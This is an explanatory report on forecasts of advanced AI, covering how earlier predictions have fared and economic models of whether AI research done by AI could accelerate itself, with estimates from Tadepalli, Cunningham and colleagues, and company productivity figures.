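| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, if this happens before 2100 | 2047 |
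| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2116 |

Different definitions explain only part of the spread. Replacing AI researchers is a narrower achievement than replacing lawyers and accountants too, but Lifland and his co-authors also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Their standard there is higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's, yet their date is two decades earlier.

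Timing may explain some of the remaining gap, because the panel answered half a year before METR's report on Anthropic. The forecasters also assume that nobody slows development, while a panel member can allow for regulation or war. The rest comes from disagreement about AI itself, including how much automated research will speed up progress.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

The *AI 2027* scenario contains many predictions that can already be checked. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Later data raised this estimate to about 75 per cent, and the August update gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent. At 65 per cent, the events that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

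The overall pace of progress relative to the forecast depends on how the graders average. Averaging by category of prediction gave 58 to 66 per cent of the predicted pace, while averaging all the predictions individually gave 75 per cent. Second Thoughts objected that the 65 per cent figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, while the graders put AI's speed-up of software research at only 17 per cent of the prediction. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast.

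The lag in research speed-up was the more serious miss, because the scenario depends on that speed-up. Yet by November, the forecasters estimated from METR's report that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. AI may have become much more useful within the year, but the two figures also come from different methods, and one covers software research while the other covers AI progress as a whole.

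Naam argues that the scenario was far too optimistic about task length. He calculates that its projected horizons are more than 100 times as long as the tasks AI completes with 80 per cent success inside AI companies. Those tasks are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The forecasters had expected real work to be harder, and Lifland's conversion allowed for a twentyfold difference, which would cover only a fifth of a hundredfold gap.

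Forecasters have also guessed too low. The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A detailed model by the researcher Tom Davidson originally put AGI in 2040, but the AI Futures Project reports that updating it for faster growth in computing power and better algorithms moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster admits having expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be four times as long as METR's; they now seem to be about 20 times as long. These errors don't answer Naam's objection, because AI could be ahead of expectations on work that a program can check and behind them on everything else.

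Kurzweil has the longest record, having predicted since 1999 that human-level AI will arrive in 2029. The AI Futures Project thinks he and others who extrapolated computing power did surprisingly well compared with their contemporaries. But 2029 hasn't arrived, so for now that judgement rests mostly on other forecasters having moved towards his date. Moravec used a similar method in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, then changed his date to 2040.

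Kurzweil's shorter-range predictions are easier to check, but people disagree about how to score them. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and judged 127 of them (86 per cent) correct or essentially correct. Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong rated far fewer of the predictions for 2009 true, and more than half of those for 2019 false.

A forecast's grade can depend heavily on whether a technology has to exist or be in common use. Kurzweil predicted, for example, that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating to a computer. Dictation software existed by then, but most people were still typing. A grader could mark the prediction wrong, or mark it right about the technology but a few years early. The second grade is generous for a forecast about AI, because the argument there is often about a few years.

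### What these models support

A forecasting model can support:

- Conditional statements. If the horizon starts at 15 minutes, doubles every 4.5 months and must reach ten years, it will do so in April 2031.
- Comparisons between assumptions. Switching from steady to shortening doublings changes that date by three years, so evidence about the curve's shape is worth more than a slightly better starting measurement.
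- Early signs to watch. On Kokotajlo's simple uplift estimate, AI should be making programmers about five times as fast by June 2027. If a careful study then finds a factor of two, his date for an automated coder is too early.

It cannot support:

- A date without its assumptions, including the assumption that no government or company slows development.
- Confident claims far beyond the data. The AI Futures Project's own rule of thumb is that a trend will last about as long as it already has, which would take METR's trend from 2019 into the early 2030s.
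- A probability that the model itself is right. Thousands of simulations show how uncertain inputs affect the date, but they all use the same equations and code. The bug that titotal found was in every one of them.

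## Whether AI research by AI feeds itself yet

Forecasts that put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assume that AI will increasingly speed up the research that produces it. AI already does much of that work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. But this help becomes a self-sustaining loop only if each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to bring the next improvement sooner, even if the developer hires nobody and buys no more chips.

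### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli's October 2026 model divides AI research into many tasks. People can do all of them, and AI can do a share, α, which measures its capability. Efficiency, ν, is how much research one unit of computing power yields on the tasks AI can do. The number of researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed. Research needs every kind of task, so extra output on one only partly makes up for a shortage on another.

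Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and AI can do half the tasks. With Tadepalli's central value for how well tasks substitute for one another, even unlimited AI labour would raise the laboratory's research capacity only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90 per cent of the tasks, that ceiling would rise to about 370 times. But if the available chips supplied only as much labour as 4,000 researchers, the total workforce would be 5,000 and capacity would rise only fivefold. Research capacity is therefore limited both by the share of tasks AI can do and by how efficiently it turns computing power into labour.

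In symbols, as the level of AI technology A rises, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as A<sup>−μ</sup> and efficiency grows as A<sup>η</sup>. The exponents λ and β have the same meaning as in Jones's equation, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below 1 here. A self-sustaining acceleration requires both of these returns ratios to exceed 1:

efficiency ratio = λη ÷ β

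capability ratio = λμ ÷ [(1 − σ)β]

The efficiency ratio exceeds 1 if doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the AI labour that the same chips supply. The capability ratio exceeds 1 if doubling cumulative effort more than doubles the maximum research capacity that human-only tasks allow. The lower ratio eventually determines how growth behaves. AI never takes over every task in this model, but runaway growth is still possible if the share left to humans shrinks fast enough.

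### Where the 49 per cent comes from

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency ratio by comparing two growth rates. AI efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year, and staff numbers at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 1.07.

Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. METR timed people on 96 tasks. For lengths above four hours, the share of total working hours spent on tasks longer than a given length falls as a power of that length. The fitted exponent is 1.31, so each doubling of the time horizon would bring about 60 per cent of the remaining human-only work within AI's reach. Tadepalli uses METR's doubling time of 131 days, attributes 46 per cent of the growth to better software, and counts only that share because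 an explosion with fixed computing power can't draw on the rest.

The table shows the results, including those from 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs.

| Returns ratio | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the input ranges are meant to span the published evidence. The figure also includes explosions in which growth accelerates only very slightly. With a ratio of 1.07, doubling cumulative research effort raises the growth rate by only about 5 per cent in the long run. If the ratio were about 6 per cent lower, the growth rate would not rise at all.

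The capability condition seems comfortably met, but the evidence for it is limited. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours. Starting the tail fit at one hour instead of four lowers the exponent to 0.52, which would reduce the central capability ratio to about 1.4.

A 50 per cent time horizon also counts a task as automated even if AI fails it half the time. Tadepalli argues that the choice of success rate doesn't matter, because the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown equally fast on METR's tasks, but they don't seem to have done so on OpenAI's own research work. On the earlier rough conversion of OpenAI's figures, the 50 per cent horizon nearly tripled between March and October, while the 80 per cent horizon rose by only about a quarter. Those growth rates would give a capability ratio of about 3.0 at 50 per cent success and 0.6 at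 80 per cent. These horizons are too short for the fitted tail to apply properly, but the comparison suggests that unreliable agents could hold back the loop even as they attempt longer tasks.

### How fast efficiency is rising

The efficiency ratio was the lower one in 80 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for the other five inputs together. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but 85 per cent of the simulations in the fastest fifth produced one.

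Researchers disagree widely about this rate. The table converts several estimates into an efficiency ratio, using the same growth in staff each time.

| What researchers estimated | Efficiency gain per year | Implied efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Training improvements that help equally at every scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |
| Computing power needed to classify images to a fixed standard | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
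| Computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Computing power needed to run a model that gets a fixed score on a science test | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level on Epoch's index | 6-fold | 2.1 |
| Efficiency of the entire process of building a model | 10-fold | 2.7 |

Tadepalli pools the first four estimates and gives half the weight to the science-test estimate, which is closest to what the model needs. That estimate covers only open models between April 2024 and November 2025, while the staff figures go back to late 2022. The sixfold figure comes from Ho and colleagues. Anson Ho published the tenfold figure in 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues cite it.

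The lowest estimate comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They could explain a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations that help more as models get larger accounted for a factor of 2,700, and everything else for a factor of only about 2.6.

This matters because computing power stops growing in this scenario. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case where capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and the quality of the algorithms, A. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 then adds nothing until the developer gets more computing power. In that case, a million AI researchers could design excellent algorithms without raising capability, because nobody would have the chips to use them.

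But Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation for the same history. Laboratories may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to build larger models every year. If computing power stopped growing, they would have reason to look for other kinds of improvement. These explanations are hard to tell apart from the historical record because computing power grew throughout.

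The ratio also depends on what counts as research input. If experiments count as well as staff, total input has grown faster, and Tadepalli's central estimate of the efficiency ratio falls below the threshold, from 1.07 to 0.80.

Other estimates of the returns ratio are also inconclusive. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put it between 1 and 4 in Forethought's 2025 report. Ho and Whitfill found 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09). Another group found 0.83 for computer chess (range about 0.53 to 1.12). Most of the central figures are above 1, but these studies measured past research by people, and AI systems might duplicate one another's work more or less often than people do.

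*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chan and colleagues' central estimate of the ratio λ/β is 1.39, based on a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. A λ above 1 means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the rate of progress, which Jones's equation rules out. Li and colleagues use the estimate to illustrate a loop that starts with a doubling time of about 4.5 months and reaches infinity in about 17 months. If λ were 1 and the ratio stayed at 1.39, the loop would take about 23 months.

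### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers, but leaves out the large amounts they need for experiments and for training their successors. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used the other 10 per cent.

Whitfill and Wu, who worked out when a shortage of experiments would prevent an intelligence explosion, also tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power, using changes in the relative price of the two. When they counted all research computing, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would let a growing AI workforce make up for the shortage. When they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models, the estimate was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. This is statistically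 indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

These results support opposite conclusions about an explosion, and Cunningham and colleagues call them inconclusive. Much depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. If small experiments reliably predict how a large model will behave, clever researchers can make a lot of progress with a fixed number of chips. Gundlach and colleagues' findings cast doubt on this, because a small experiment could miss an innovation that helps only at large scale.

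Tadepalli's model may be too pessimistic in other ways. It treats an AI that chooses research projects better than any person as merely more efficient at that task. An AI with such exceptional judgement might need fewer experiments to reach the same result, which the model can't represent. The model also doesn't cover full automation, which some forecasters expect within a few years.

### Cunningham's threshold of 15 per cent

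Cunningham and colleagues avoid a full description of research tasks and multiply three quantities instead:

- how many times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles;
- how much research effort rises with each extra point on Epoch's capabilities index;
- how much the index rises when efficiency improves.

The loop accelerates if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: how much efficiency rises with research effort, how many index points a gain in efficiency adds, and how much each index point increases research effort. The first is estimated at 1, because efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. The second, estimated from Epoch's data, is about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The third must then be at least 0.15, or about 15 per cent more research effort per index point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic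 would meet this condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15 per cent.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages 9 per cent a point, whereas 15 per cent a point would require about a ninefold gain. The researchers think the staff estimate is probably too high. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops appear to be strengthening.

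An average over 16 points could hide a recent change. Suppose that productivity rose by half over the first 12 points, then reached four times its starting level over the last four. It would have risen by 28 per cent per point over those last four, well above the threshold. The paper's conclusion is therefore stronger for 2025 and early 2026 as a whole than for the most recent models.

The threshold also depends on the disputed rate of efficiency progress. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and a real fourfold gain in productivity would exceed it. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If progress did not speed up to match, each unit of research effort was producing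 less progress.

Cunningham and colleagues add that a loop could accelerate in a narrow set of abilities. AI might improve faster at tasks with a clear score, such as making a training program run faster, than at work that is hard to check. They report that models already beat people on some optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. An AI restricted to easily checked improvements might produce only a temporary burst of growth.

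### Faster work and faster progress

AI companies mostly publish figures on how much work AI does. Anthropic's index divides its model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted by the staff time each takes, according to Tadepalli. Ratings run from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. The share of work at level 4 or above rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, where AI does large pieces of the work under close direction.

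That is a very rapid change in who does the work, although Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. The ratings don't measure how much sooner the work gets done. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and do them no faster than people did, or lead very few and still remove the main source of delay.

OpenAI counts the time its agents spend running. Li and colleagues report that it measured 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, and Pistillo and colleagues report that the figure had reached 5.7 by November. But 5.7 agent-workdays do not equal the work of 5.7 extra researchers. Agents may repeat one another's work or follow a bad idea for hours, and OpenAI was also adding computing power over this period. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, or about 880,000 agent-hours for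 a single result. Agent time can evidently grow much faster than the number of discoveries.

In September, OpenAI said that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct it and choose the research priorities. That month, Naam read OpenAI's data on real research tasks as showing flat performance. The figures to October fit that reading less well, because the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed on their own had more than doubled since March. The agents still failed to finish most of these tasks without help, so his later point about reliability still holds.

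The measured speedups are smaller the closer the measure is to research progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain in their own productivity, while technical workers in a broader METR survey estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In an assessment of Anthropic published in November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

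These figures are compatible. If AI made 57 per cent of the work eight times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would go twice as fast. Further gains in the accelerated part would make little difference, and the developer would benefit most from automating the work people still did. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude sessions at Anthropic are waiting for human input around 80 per cent of the time, so companies have a strong incentive to remove people from more of the process.

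Research judgement is one of the tasks still left to humans, and AI may be improving at it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of Claude's and human researchers' choices about what to do next in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, while Claude models from 2025 had matched the researchers. Choosing the next step is easier than choosing a worthwhile project, but it is a closer measure of research taste than the number of lines of code.

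METR's finding is the best evidence so far that AI has sped up overall progress as well as individual tasks. However, the estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and Pistillo and colleagues note that most of the decisive evidence was withheld from the published version. Anthropic has said only that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

Even a confirmed doubling would not show that the loop sustains itself. Suppose a laboratory starts running agents on chips it previously used for something else, and research goes twice as fast. The pace will stay at that level if the agents' later improvements only offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and will keep rising without more chips if they more than offset it. The laboratory would report the same doubling in the first year in either case. The difference matters for OpenAI's 100-fold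 shift of computing power towards coding agents, because a company can reallocate its chips only until the agents have all of them.

### What would settle the matter

Several measurements would narrow the dispute, most of which Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies to publish:

- The computing power used to train models since 2024, along with efficiency gains at several model sizes. These would show how fast efficiency is rising and whether the gains depend on ever larger models.
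- Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI agents, reported separately each year. Without these shares, nobody can tell how fast total research effort has grown.
- Trials that randomly give research teams different amounts of AI labour and experimental computing. If teams with more AI labour did little better until they also got more computing, experiments would be the bottleneck.
- The share of actual technical advances that AI produced, instead of its share of the code.

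Trials of this kind would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. Answers of 1.1 times, 1.2 times and 2 times would suggest that the laboratory needs the two together. Such answers are only opinions, but companies could collect them within weeks.

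The figures published since October fill few of these gaps. METR's assessment covers progress but omits evidence that outsiders would need to check it. OpenAI's latest count of agent-workdays measures activity, and Pistillo and colleagues think such measures have an uncertain relationship to research progress and will soon stop being informative, if they haven't already.

Even with better data, it would take time to detect a runaway. Li and colleagues model improvements that arrive at random moments and derive how many an observer must see to tell steady growth from acceleration. If each improvement raises capability by 10 per cent and the loop is as strong as Chan and colleagues' central estimate, the observer must see about 29 improvements to have a 5 per cent chance of error in either direction. By then capability would have grown about 16-fold, and roughly 11 months would have passed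 of the 17 expected before the model's mathematical singularity. This assumes the observer sees every improvement as it happens and already knows the starting rate. People outside the laboratories see only occasional model releases and company reports, so they would probably recognise the acceleration even later.
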